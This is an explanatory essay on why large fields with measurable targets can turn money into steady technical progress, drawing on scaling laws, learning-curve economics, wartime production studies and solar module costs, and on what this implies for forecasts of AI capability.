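# Why industrial-scale technical progress is less limited by ideas than basic research, and what this implies for AI timelines

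## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Some technical progress requires a new idea, and some requires only more production, testing and refinement of a known approach. A chipmaker working on its next processor starts with a manufacturing process that works. Its engineers know what they want (smaller transistors, fewer faulty chips on each wafer), can measure whether a change helped, and can split the work among thousands of people. A physicist looking for an unknown law of nature has few of these advantages. She doesn't know which experiment will matter or how long the search will take, and for long stretches she can't tell whether she is getting closer. Doubling the budget would very likely produce better chips, but it might not help the physicist find anything.

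Some forecasters and AI researchers think that artificial intelligence now advances more like chipmaking than like physics, in that it is less limited by new ideas. This matters for AI timelines, the forecasts of when AI systems will reach specified levels of capability, because spending and chip production are much easier to project than the date of a discovery.

### The economic terms

In economics, an idea is a piece of knowledge, such as a design or a method, that any number of people can use at once without using it up. Once one engineer has worked out a better way to etch a wafer, every factory can etch that way. A rival input, such as a chip, a factory or an hour of work, can serve only one user at a time. While a machine is etching one firm's wafer, no other firm can use that machine.

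Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts with a factory that doubles all its rival inputs. Output at least doubles, since the firm can do the same things twice. Doubling the inputs to research may not double progress, because two teams may arrive at the same design, and a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. Extra money speeds up research only to the extent that researchers can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

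A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits output even when the other inputs grow. For example, a plant with a hundred etching machines but only enough electricity for sixty can run only sixty, so adding more machines would not raise its output.

The elasticity of an output *Y* with respect to an input *X* is the percentage change in *Y* when *X* rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. In symbols, it is ∂log *Y* / ∂log *X*. Suppose that one percent more test equipment gives a chipmaker 0.3 percent more working designs. The elasticity is then 0.3, and if it stays constant, doubling the equipment raises the number of designs by about 23 percent (2 to the power 0.3 is about 1.23).

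The elasticity of substitution is a separate quantity that measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is near zero, each input is useless without the other. If every machine needs its own technician, output depends only on whichever is scarcer, so ten machines and five technicians produce no more than five of each. At the opposite extreme, a power station that can burn either gas or oil can replace one fuel with the other. Low substitution creates bottlenecks, because as machines are added to a fixed number of technicians, the elasticity of output with respect to machines falls towards zero. AI companies may face this problem with researchers and experimental compute, the computing power they spend on trial runs rather than on the final training of a released model.

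Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by research effort. If a firm needs twice as many engineers to achieve the same yearly gain, its research productivity has halved.

### The argument in four steps

In this report, industrial-scale progress means the improvement of a known kind of product by a large, well-funded field with a measurable target. Basic research means work aimed at new understanding, where neither the result nor the route to it is known beforehand.

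1. A large field with a known path and a measurable target can turn money into progress.
2. AI has become such a field.
3. So AI capabilities grow about as fast as the inputs to AI development.
4. So a forecast should extrapolate those inputs and ask when their growth will slow.

Industrial progress also uses ideas, usually many small ones. The claim is only that progress in a large field seldom stops for lack of any particular idea.

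The argument has no single agreed source. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the first step in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that once researchers had found a training recipe that improved reliably with more data and computing power, companies had "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". Open-ended research is harder to invest in because researchers are essentially told to go away and come up with something. Sutskever dated this "age of scaling" to roughly 2020 to 2025 and believes that an age of research has since returned. If so, that would weaken the second step.

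Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, supplied much of the reasoning about large fields in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could advance very suddenly. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) first argued over whether the most dangerous AI system would come from a crowded field or surprise the people working in it. Christiano held that things are easier to improve when nobody has spent much money on them, and predicted that companies would spend enormous sums on AI. In a later session of the debate, he added that big jumps become much rarer as a technology grows more important and "more industry-like rather than innovation like".

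Christiano claims that progress is smooth, and a forecaster can extrapolate a trend that rarely jumps. But smooth progress can still be slow, and smoothness alone does not show that more money brings faster progress. Showing that requires evidence that capability responds to inputs at a known rate.

Spending on AI research has grown as expected. Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and development. Four years later, Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI were spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments.

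### What places a field on the range

Industry and basic research are the ends of a range, and most fields lie between them. Where a field lies depends mainly on whether it has a known target, how quickly results can be measured, how easily the work can be divided, and how large the field is.

Duraisamy (2025) writes in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that the goal is unclear in his own field, turbulence research, and that for some problems nobody can say what would count as progress. He contrasts this with chess and Go, where the rules are fixed and a player can easily check the result. Drug development falls in between, because developers can measure a great deal but have no single score for weighing efficacy against side effects, access and cost.

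In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AI has a measurable target. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure "real actual AI progress" and asked what the vertical axis of such a graph would be. Christiano suggested tracking either how much computing power a fixed task requires as methods improve, or how good the output is when resources are held fixed. Researchers now use both kinds of measure, which partly supports Christiano. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists of how far AI can speed up its own development, warns that the common capability measures have flaws. It also separates "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. AI could therefore behave like an industry on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and much less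 so on other tasks.

How much money a field can absorb at once is limited by how far its work can be divided into tasks done at the same time. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise productivity at a robot factory. No number of extra engineers could double it in ten minutes, because somebody has to identify an improvement, install it and test it before the next round can begin. A good simulator of the production line would let engineers run tests in parallel, so the factory could use more engineers. AI experiments have the same difficulty, since parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts to finish.

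The size of a field matters because a small field leaves easy gains for a newcomer. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the earlier trend by a wide margin. Christiano attributes this to a large laboratory taking over from the individual programmers who had set the previous standard. Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo broke the trend even though it contained little new AI technology. He agreed that size matters for chips, where he thought it "legitimately hard" to get transistors 50 percent better ahead of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. But he questioned where to draw a field's boundaries. Somebody might put a billion dollars into an unusual part of AI before anyone else had put in a hundred million, and the size of the whole industry would not ensure smooth progress in that part. This seems to me the hardest objection to the second step, because pointing to total spending on AI does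 not answer it.

A field can also move from basic research toward industry. A follow-up discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues considered Christiano's remark that the Wright brothers' aircraft had to get much better before it was important, and that aviation became more like an industry as that happened. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives rough time scales for the two stages in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and then major variations on the same idea often appear in a rush, every six months or so. He counts about sixty years of research behind today's language models. An industrial phase can therefore depend on a long period of basic research that nobody could have scheduled.

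### Compute and scaling laws

The third step, that capabilities keep pace with inputs, depends on how developers make AI models. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, the first and best-understood phase, a computer gives the model a piece of text, has it predict the next word, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the number of calculations used in training, which rises with the size of the model and the amount of text.

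A scaling law is a pattern researchers have observed in which error falls along a predictable curve as training compute grows. To a good approximation, the part of the error that training can remove follows a power law. It is proportional to *T* to the power −*b*, where *T* is training compute and *b* is a small number that researchers estimate from experiments. Every doubling of compute therefore cuts that part of the error by the same percentage. With an illustrative *b* of 0.05, a doubling removes about 3 percent of it and a tenfold increase removes about 11 percent. The returns diminish predictably, so a company can fit the curve on small, cheap runs before paying for a large one.

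Better methods shift the curve by reducing the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that compute, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. By 2026, improved methods had cut the training time needed to match its pre-training error by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

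Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that trains with four times the compute and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. This calculation works only if a better method helps small and large models equally. It fails for scale-dependent innovations, whose advantage over older methods appears only with enough compute and grows as compute increases.

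To connect a model's error in predicting words with its capabilities, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI derives from many tests. Plotted against the logarithm of training compute, the score has looked close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude. On the slope they report, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points and each tenfold increase about 15. Capabilities grow "about as fast" as inputs in the sense that when effective compute multiplies by the same factor every year, the score rises by the same number of points every year.

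The evidence is strongest for pre-training. Companies now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for this kind of training are largely unpublished. Data on the compute used for individual models has also been scarce since 2024.

### Why the argument cuts both ways

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and a common estimate for algorithmic efficiency is threefold a year. Together they multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 each year, which corresponds to 16 to 18 points on the slope above. Sustaining this growth requires many people to keep finding better methods, but no exceptional insight, and a field of this size employs many people to do that work.

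If training compute stopped growing because capital, chips or electricity ran short, but efficiency still tripled every year, the yearly gain would drop to about 7 points. The gain could be larger, since some estimates put efficiency growth as high as tenfold a year. It could also be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, so a chip shortage might slow that progress too. Anyone who expects rapid progress because spending is rising should therefore expect it to slow when spending levels off.

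The one exception to this link would be self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems contribute so much to AI research that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs. A forecast based only on money, chips and power would then predict progress that is too slow. AI systems already help with AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation of September 2026 suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough for this, though it appears to be strengthening.

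## How can an industry improve a product without a new basic idea?

A company that already knows how to make a product can try variations on the design and keep the ones that work. It can build larger plants and buy better equipment, and its staff learn as they produce more. In a large industry many small improvements arrive every year, so total progress is steadier than the results of any single project. These methods all have limits, and a new basic idea matters most when an industry nears them.

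### Searching among variations of a known design

*Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) explains falling production costs as the result of random search. In its model, factory staff try techniques from a fixed set of possibilities, and the factory adopts a new technique only if it costs less than the current one.

Suppose that the cost of a process can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely in each trial. After *m* trials, the factory uses the cheapest technique it has found. The chance that one trial gives a cost above some value *x* is 1 − *x*, so the chance that all *m* trials do is (1 − *x*)^*m*. Adding up that chance over every *x* between 0 and 1 gives the expected lowest cost:

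∫₀¹ (1 − *x*)^*m* d*x* = 1/(*m* + 1)

The same answer follows without calculus. The *m* results divide the line from 0 to 1 into *m* + 1 gaps with the same average length. The lowest cost is the length of the first gap, so its expected value is 1/(*m* + 1), which is 0.10 after 9 trials and 0.01 after 99.

The first tenfold reduction in cost took 9 trials, the second took another 90, and a third would take another 900. The chance that a trial beats all the earlier ones is 1/2 for the second trial, 1/3 for the third and 1/100 for the hundredth, so only about five of the first 99 trials improve the process. But each success still halves the cost on average, however low it already is. Because successes become rarer without becoming proportionally smaller, cost falls as a power law in the number of trials.

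This factory can lower its costs just by buying more trials, even if nobody there understands why one technique is cheaper than another. But to get the same percentage gain every year, it must multiply its total number of trials by the same factor every year, so its research productivity falls steadily.

The formula also assumes that techniques with a cost near zero exist. If materials and energy set a minimum cost of 0.2, 99 trials bring the expected cost to 0.208, and further trials can save at most another 4 percent. This is consistent with Muth's theory, in which a search within a fixed population of techniques eventually stops reducing costs.

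### Parts that have to change together

Most products have many parts, and changing one part often means changing others. A factory that replaces a forklift with a conveyor belt may have to move the machines at both ends. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled this with a simple procedure:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find all the parts whose costs depend on it.
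3. Draw a new random cost for every part in that cluster.
4. Keep the changes only if the total cost of the cluster falls.

Larger clusters are much harder to improve. Suppose again that each part's new cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the cluster currently costs 0.1 in total. If the cluster has one part, a trial succeeds 10 percent of the time. With two parts, the two new costs must add up to less than 0.1, which happens in 0.5 percent of trials. With three parts, it happens about once in 6,000 trials. For a cluster of *d* parts with a total cost *C* below 1, the chance of success is *C*^*d*/*d*!.

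This flattens the curve. If one part can change alone, the factory needs about twice as many trials to halve the cost. If two parts must change together, it needs four times as many, and for three parts it needs eight times as many. The long-run relation between cost and the number of trials *t* is:

cost ∝ *t*^(−*α*), where *α* = 1/(*γd*)

Here *γ* measures how rare cheap options are for a single part. It equals 1 when all costs are equally likely and is higher when low costs are rarer. McNerney and colleagues report that *α* is typically about 0.32 in industrial data. Since 2 to the power −0.32 is about 0.80, each doubling reduces cost by about 20 percent. In the model, the cost of a product with *γ* = 1 and clusters of three parts falls by a similar 21 percent.

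The total number of parts has no effect on the long-run rate of improvement, though a product with more parts takes longer to reach it. The part that is hardest to improve limits this rate. Engineers can improve a part by reworking any cluster that includes it, and they make the fastest progress by reworking the smallest one. For some parts even the smallest cluster is large, and these parts eventually account for most of the product's cost. A company can therefore speed up later progress by redesigning a product so that its parts depend less on one another.

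McNerney and colleagues derived a curve of the right shape, but they only proposed testing the model against the designs of real products. The test would be difficult because *γ* and the number of trials are hard to measure. Most studies use cumulative production in place of the number of trials, which assumes that a company tries more improvements as it makes more units. The engineers in the model are also less capable than real ones, since they choose at random and remember nothing. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that this family of models leaves out the exchange between science and technology. So the model shows that blind search could produce the observed pattern, but real industries may produce it in other ways.

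### Larger plants and better equipment

A company can also lower its costs by building the same thing bigger. Chemical Engineering's *Why Big Always Wins* explains that manufacturers form most tanks, pipes and reactors from flat material. A tank that is twice as long, wide and high needs four times as much sheet metal but holds eight times as much liquid. If the cost is proportional to the amount of metal, it rises with capacity to the power of two thirds, so doubling the capacity reduces the cost per litre by about 21 percent.

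Engineers use exponents like this to estimate the price of a plant. Process Engineering's *Cost/Capacity Relationships from First Principles* derives an exponent of about 0.64 for an example plant, so doubling the capacity raises the total cost by 56 percent and lowers the cost per unit of capacity by 22 percent. The exponent varies widely between machines. One type of air compressor has an exponent of only 0.28. Jaw crushers, which break up rock, have an exponent of 1.2, so doubling the capacity multiplies the price by 2.3, and two small crushers are cheaper than one with twice the capacity.

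As a plant grows and serves a wider area, collecting raw materials and delivering the output can become more expensive. *Analysis of Factors Affecting Least-Cost Size of Plant* included these costs for milk plants and rural grain stores, and the larger plants still had costs 20 to 30 percent below those of average plants. Costs kept falling up to the largest size in the data. But a company can make progress this way only until it has built the largest plant that its market can support.

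Larger production also lets workers specialise. Adam Smith described a pin factory in which ten workers divided about eighteen tasks among themselves and made 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He thought that one of them working alone could not have made 20 in a day. He attributed the difference partly to machines, which he thought people invented for the separate tasks because the work was divided.

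Better equipment often comes from another industry. *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing* (Young 1993) uses the steam engine as its main example. James Watt's engine of 1765 was so crudely made that mines used it mostly for pumping water, and workers stuffed rags into the gap between piston and cylinder. John Wilkinson's boring mill of 1776 closed the gap, and William Murdock's gears of 1781 let the engine turn a wheel. Both inventions were clever, but neither changed the engine's basic principle. Refining the steam engine took so long that waterwheels and turbines still supplied 48 percent of the primary power in American manufacturing in 1869.

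### Learning by doing

In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright published graphs showing that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell in a regular way as a factory built more of them. His finding became known as Wright's law, or the learning curve. If *y* is the number of units produced so far, the cost of the next one is:

*C*(*y*) = *C*(1) × *y*^(−*a*)

Every doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*a*). With *a* = 0.32, the fourth plane takes 80 percent as much labour as the second. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) reported this pattern for aircraft assembly. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright's original claim was about the average labour cost of all the planes built so far. After the first few units, his version gives the same percentage fall per doubling.

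Governments often use Wright's law to justify subsidies. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe the argument that extra production will lower a young industry's costs until it can compete. This works only if producing more causes costs to fall, and some of the causation may run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

Some of the cost reduction that Wright's law attributes to learning may also come from scale. In *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina points out that Wright's reasons for falling costs, such as more skilled workers and better use of tools, closely match Adam Smith's. A growing factory usually increases both its yearly output and its cumulative output, so the effects of scale and learning are hard to separate. Mishina therefore studied Boeing's wartime B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, which expanded quickly and then cut back.

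In September 1941 a plant building B-17s used 142,837 hours of direct labour per airframe. By August 1944 it used only 15,316. A simple fit of Wright's law gives a 28 percent fall in hours for each doubling of cumulative production. But when the plant reduced its output, the hours per airframe rose to 21,357 by December 1944, which Wright's law cannot explain because cumulative production was still growing. Mishina found that the current rate of production and the highest rate the plant had ever reached explained the data much better. Once he included these, cumulative production added almost no explanatory power.

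Mishina concluded that the plant learned by solving the problems of expansion, and that most of the learning took place among the managers who coordinated the flow of parts. Better manual skills could not have saved nearly as many hours. The evidence comes from only one plant, and Mishina accepts that the switch to building another bomber may have hidden some learning during the cutback. But the economist Kenneth Arrow had reached a similar view in 1962, when he brought learning by doing into the theory of economic growth. According to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, he concluded that people learn from solving new problems rather than from repeating old ones.

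Arrow also cited the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, which made no new investment for 15 years, yet raised its output per working hour by almost 2 percent a year. So a factory can improve without expanding, though far more slowly than the B-17 plant did. If rapid learning depends on expansion, an industry will learn much more slowly as soon as production levels off, even if the factories stay busy. Wright's law also predicts this slowdown, because at constant output each doubling of cumulative production takes twice as long as the one before.

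Economists disagree about whether learning ever runs out. Hirschmann told managers that further improvements are always possible as long as people look for them. Young thinks each process contains only a limited amount to learn. If experience were enough, he argues, technology would have improved steadily throughout history, because people have always produced things. But for millennia Europeans used a harness that choked their horses, until Avar invaders brought a better one in the sixth century. Young also cites a study of British steel rails that found no significant learning in the last 25 of its 50 years of data.

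Jovanovic (1995) gives a common formula for learning with a limit. If *q* is productivity and *c* is the highest level that the process allows, then:

d*q*/d*t* = *b*(*c* − *q*)

Productivity grows in proportion to the gap that remains. For example, if a factory starts at 1, has a limit of 5 and closes half the gap each year, its productivity is 3 after one year, 4 after two and 4.5 after three. The early part of this growth curve can look much like Wright's law, so a forecaster with only a few years of data may have trouble telling whether a limit is near.

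### Why many small improvements give steady progress

Suppose that an industry makes *n* improvements in an average year, that they are all the same size, and that they arrive independently of one another. The number in any particular year then has a standard deviation of √*n*. Dividing by the average gives the relative spread:

√*n*/*n* = 1/√*n*

With an average of 4 improvements a year, the relative spread is 50 percent, so a year with 2 and a year with 6 are both normal. With an average of 400, the spread is 5 percent, and most years fall between 380 and 420. The larger industry makes steadier progress because it averages over more projects, so it doesn't need luckier or more reliable researchers.

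A shortage of money or a delay at one supplier can affect every project at once, in which case the projects are not independent. Adding more projects that depend on the same supplier does not average out that risk.

Unequal sizes cause a bigger problem. Suppose 396 of the 400 yearly improvements have size 1 and the other 4 have size 100, so the four large ones provide about half of all progress. The relative spread is then 25 percent rather than 5, because one large improvement more or less changes the year's total by about an eighth. If the sizes have a heavy tail, meaning extremely large improvements are rare but not rare enough to ignore, averaging works even less well. For example, if the chance of an improvement larger than *s* falls in proportion to *s*^(−1.5), having a hundred times as many improvements reduces the typical relative spread by a factor of about 4.6, compared with 10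 in the simple case. If the chance falls only in proportion to 1/*s* or more slowly, averaging does not produce steady progress.

McNerney and colleagues found a similar contrast when they simulated products with seven parts. In one design, the four slowest parts shared most of the cost, and the total fell fairly steadily. In another, a single slow part came to account for most of the cost. Its cost could stay flat for long periods and then drop sharply when a trial improved the part. Progress on a product with thousands of parts can therefore be uneven if one part accounts for most of the cost.

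Robert Solow's model in *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'* combines the two patterns. Continuous improvement lowers labour requirements fairly smoothly, while separate innovations arrive at random and lower them in jumps. Christiano's expectation that AI will progress smoothly similarly requires that no small group of improvements matters far more than the rest.

### How a new basic idea changes the search

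*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) treats applied research as a search within a given distribution of possible results. Basic research can raise the average of that distribution, widen it, or provide a new distribution.

The model is based on the history of sugarcane. At first, growers did not know that cane could reproduce sexually. They planted cuttings, so nearly all their plants were identical and they had little to choose from. Once breeders discovered how to make cane flower, they could cross plants at random and select the best seedlings. Later they learned to choose the parents for particular traits.

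Returns from random crosses declined at a research station in Barbados. The station used them to release ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 it began to choose the parents deliberately, and that programme produced 14 commercially important varieties in the next ten years. During that decade, the station had to test about 13,000 seedlings for each success with random crosses. With chosen parents, it needed 1,800 for each of the first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine. Both programmes ran at the same station, so the difference probably came mainly from which crosses the breeders were searching.

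New possibilities don't always require a discovery. Evenson and Kislev mention the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, which collected 15,000 varieties of rice. This gave breeders a much wider range of genetic material without any new theory of breeding.

In their main example, Evenson and Kislev draw trial results from an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit, so a better result is always possible. But the *n*th trial raises the expected best result by an amount proportional to 1/*n*, so eventually another trial costs more than its expected benefit, and research stops. Evenson and Kislev call this technological exhaustion. A cheaper method of testing can restart the search without a new basic idea.

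Their model also has a result that challenges the case for industrial-scale progress. If basic knowledge advances at a constant rate and the number of trials per year stays constant, technology eventually improves at the same rate as basic knowledge. Running more trials each year brings technology closer to what basic knowledge allows but doesn't change the long-run rate of progress.

That long run can take decades to arrive. Suppose that crop yields from different trials have a standard deviation of 1 and that basic research raises all of them by 0.1 a year. Doubling the number of trials per year eventually raises yields by about 0.7, or seven years of ordinary progress, and about 90 percent of this gain arrives within twenty years. This holds only if the number of trials then stays constant. If it grows by 10 percent a year, yields in the model keep rising by about 0.1 a year even when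 basic research stops. An industry can therefore keep improving a product without new basic ideas as long as its inputs keep growing and the distribution has no upper limit.

Young assumes that each product can be improved only so far, so in his model growth cannot continue without new inventions. But when markets are very large or invention is cheap, inventors produce new technologies faster than workers can learn to use them well. The economy then grows only as fast as workers learn, and paying inventors more does not change its long-run growth.

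## What drove progress in past industries?

Larger plants, practice, research and borrowed ideas can all make a product cheaper, and it is hard to tell from a chart of falling costs which of them is responsible. Economists have looked for the causes by comparing many products and by breaking down the cost of a single product. Their results support the view that large industries can turn money into progress, but also suggest that much of the money has to go to research, because repeating the same work brings only part of the gain.

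### Why experience and time are hard to separate

Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls as cumulative production grows. A competing rule, the generalised Moore's law, has cost falling by a fixed percentage every year. It is named after Gordon Moore, who described how quickly the number of transistors on a chip was growing. An industry can speed up progress by producing more if experience with production causes the fall in cost, but not if costs fall for other reasons, such as advances elsewhere in the economy.

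Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested these rules and several others on 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the earlier part of a technology's record and compared its forecasts with what happened next. According to *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was "not far behind". *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. In the vast majority of cases, both rules missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

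The two rules perform alike because production in most industries grows at a fairly steady rate. Suppose that output rises by 40 percent a year and the exponent in Wright's law is 0.32. After many years of such growth, cumulative production also rises by 40 percent a year, so each year the cost is multiplied by:

1.4^(−0.32) ≈ 0.90

The cost falls by about 10 percent a year, which fits both Moore's law and Wright's law. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) also points out that the two laws can be compatible.

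A statistician might try to measure both effects with one equation. If *C* is cost, *y* is cumulative production and *t* is time in years, then:

log *C* = *k* − *a* log *y* − *mt*

Here *a* measures the effect of experience, *m* measures the effect of time, and *k* is a constant. But when cumulative production grows at a steady rate *g*, log *y* equals *gt* plus a constant. The equation becomes:

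log *C* = *k*′ − (*ag* + *m*)*t*

The data determine only the sum *ag* + *m*. In this example, *g* is the natural logarithm of 1.4, or about 0.336, and the sum is about 0.108. Past costs would be the same whether experience accounted for all, half, or none of that sum.

The difference appears only when growth changes. Suppose that output stops growing and stays at its latest level for ten years. At the start, cumulative production is 3.5 times the latest year's output, and at the end it is 13.5 times. The three explanations now give very different forecasts:

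| Explanation of past progress | *a* | *m* | Cost after ten years, as a share of today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience only | 0.32 | 0 | 65% |
| Half experience, half time | 0.16 | 0.054 | 47% |
| Time only | 0 | 0.108 | 34% |

Cumulative production adds up all the earlier years, so one good or bad year hardly changes it. Ordinary ups and downs in production therefore do little to show what drove progress. Causes are also hard to separate in AI, because computing power and research effort have grown together.

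Research spending is a possible third variable in the equation, but it often grows alongside the other two. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes a two-factor curve in which cost depends separately on production and on research. This curve can give better forecasts when production and research grow at different rates, but energy researchers more often use the simple curve because they lack the data for the two-factor one.

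A forecaster can still make use of a trend without knowing what causes it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the costs of 53 technologies as random walks with drift. In such a model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation *K*, and the forecaster estimates the trend from *n* years of data, the variance of a forecast *h* years ahead is:

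*K*²(*h* + *h*²/*n*)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. With *K* = 0.1 and ten years of data, a ten-year forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the true cost has about a two-in-three chance of falling within a factor of 1.6 of the forecast. Farmer and Lafond used a version with correlated shocks and found that it described the errors well for many technologies. A forecaster can use this to judge how far to trust a trend while its causes continue, but not to predict what will happen if investment stops.

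### Production in the Second World War

Separating the effects of experience from those of time requires an industry whose output changes abruptly for reasons unrelated to cost. American arms production in the Second World War is a good example. Output rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, and the armed forces bought what they needed whether or not it had become cheaper.

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) assembled three sets of wartime data: 152 monthly records of labour productivity for ships, aircraft and ground vehicles; the fall in unit cost for more than 500 military products; and price indices for ten categories of contract. They attributed roughly half of the average fall in cost to experience with the particular product and half to a time trend shared by all products. The published version (2022) also describes the two effects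 as similar in size.

One of the products was Ford's M-20 armoured car. Production began in May 1943, reached 400 vehicles a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each vehicle kept falling more or less continuously. At Boeing's B-17 plant, by contrast, Mishina found that productivity stopped improving once the plant cut its output. Mishina rejected cumulative production as a cause, but Lafond and colleagues say that this conclusion does not generalise to their data.

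The even split is an average, and experience reduced the cost of some products much more than others. It also doesn't show how experience reduced costs. A factory that produces more may do more research or buy better machines, and if the benefits grow with production, they appear in the statistics as experience. Similarly, the time trend includes ideas from other industries and general improvements in the economy, so it doesn't measure the contribution of new ideas alone.

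Other wartime studies suggest that simple practice explains less than the learning curve implies. Ilzetzki found in *Learning by necessity* that plants took active steps to become more productive when government orders surged. The effect was especially strong in plants already using their workers and equipment heavily. This fits Mishina's view that factories learn by solving the problems of expansion.

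The Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War, were long a standard example of learning by doing. A 1965 study attributed the large fall in labour per ship to what workers and organisations had learned. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) added investment records from the National Archives, which substantially changed the estimated rate of learning. According to Lafond and colleagues, Thompson concluded that labour productivity improved mostly because the yards had more capital.

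Missing data on equipment can exaggerate learning. Suppose, as an invented example, that output per hour doubles while equipment per worker triples, and that the elasticity of output with respect to equipment is one third. The equipment alone multiplies output per hour by 3^(1/3), or 1.44, which leaves a factor of only 1.39 for learning and everything else. Someone without the equipment data would credit them with the whole doubling. Thompson's correction works on the same principle as this calculation.

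Thompson also found evidence that the yards achieved part of the measured gain by lowering the ships' quality. If a yard saves labour by building a worse ship, the learning curve overstates its progress.

Management may have mattered too. A 1945 study of wartime shipbuilding, which Lafond and colleagues cite, found that the rate at which costs fell varied more between yards than between types of ship within a yard. Accumulated production cannot easily explain this if some yards learned far more than others from similar work.

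The Liberty ships are a reason to doubt learning by doing, but not the value of investment. A government can order more shipyard equipment much as it can order more ships, but it would be a mistake to expect the same gains from more ships alone.

### What made solar modules cheaper

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) examines the product itself instead of comparing its cost with its total production. It covers crystalline silicon solar panels, whose cost per watt fell from $29.07 in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars.

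Their model divides the cost of a module into silicon, other materials, and plant running costs. It divides the total by the module's power and by the yield, the share of production that is not faulty. A module with more efficient cells produces more watts from the same materials and labour, so every part of the cost per watt falls. The model also assumes that doubling a plant's size lowers its running costs per module by about 17 percent.

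The savings from any one improvement are hard to isolate because the improvements multiply each other. Between 1980 and 2001, the share of sunlight that solar modules converted into electricity rose from 8 percent to 13 percent. This would have saved $11.18 a watt if it had happened before any other change, but only $2.55 if it had happened last, after everything else had made the modules cheaper. Kavlak and colleagues avoid choosing an order by applying the proportional improvement to an average of the costs over the period. They estimate that it saved $5.96 a watt, about 24 percent of the total fall in cost in those years.

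They then grouped the improvements by cause. Research included anything that needed a laboratory or a non-routine activity such as an experimental production line. Learning by doing covered only small improvements from repeated, routine manufacturing. Economies of scale came from larger plants and from buying or producing materials in larger quantities.

On this classification, research accounts for 59 percent of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012, scale for 22 percent and learning by doing for 7 percent. Applying the same rules to the costs in each period gives the other columns of this table:

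| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 61% | 43% | 59% |
| Scale | 19% | 46% | 22% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other causes | 13% | 4% | 12% |

The totals for the whole period mostly reflect the years before 2001, when $25 of the $28 saving occurred. But costs fell faster in percentage terms after 2001, by about 11 percent a year compared with 9 percent before. In those later years, the typical plant grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts of modules a year. Weighting each period by its percentage fall in cost lowers the share of research to about 54 percent and raises the share of scale to about 30 percent.

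The shares also depend on the model. A 2006 study by Gregory Nemet attributed 46 percent of the savings between 1980 and 2001 to larger plants, while Kavlak and colleagues attributed only 8 percent to them. Nemet assumed that every cost, including materials, falls as a plant grows. Both studies nevertheless found that learning by doing had a limited effect.

Most of this research improved a known product with a clear target, so its large share doesn't contradict the claim that industrial progress depends less on new ideas. Engineers made wafers thinner, wasted less silicon when cutting them, and added coatings that reflect less light. The technology was crystalline silicon throughout, and no single change accounted for a quarter or more of the savings over the whole period. Kavlak and colleagues think this spread of causes may explain why costs fell so steadily.

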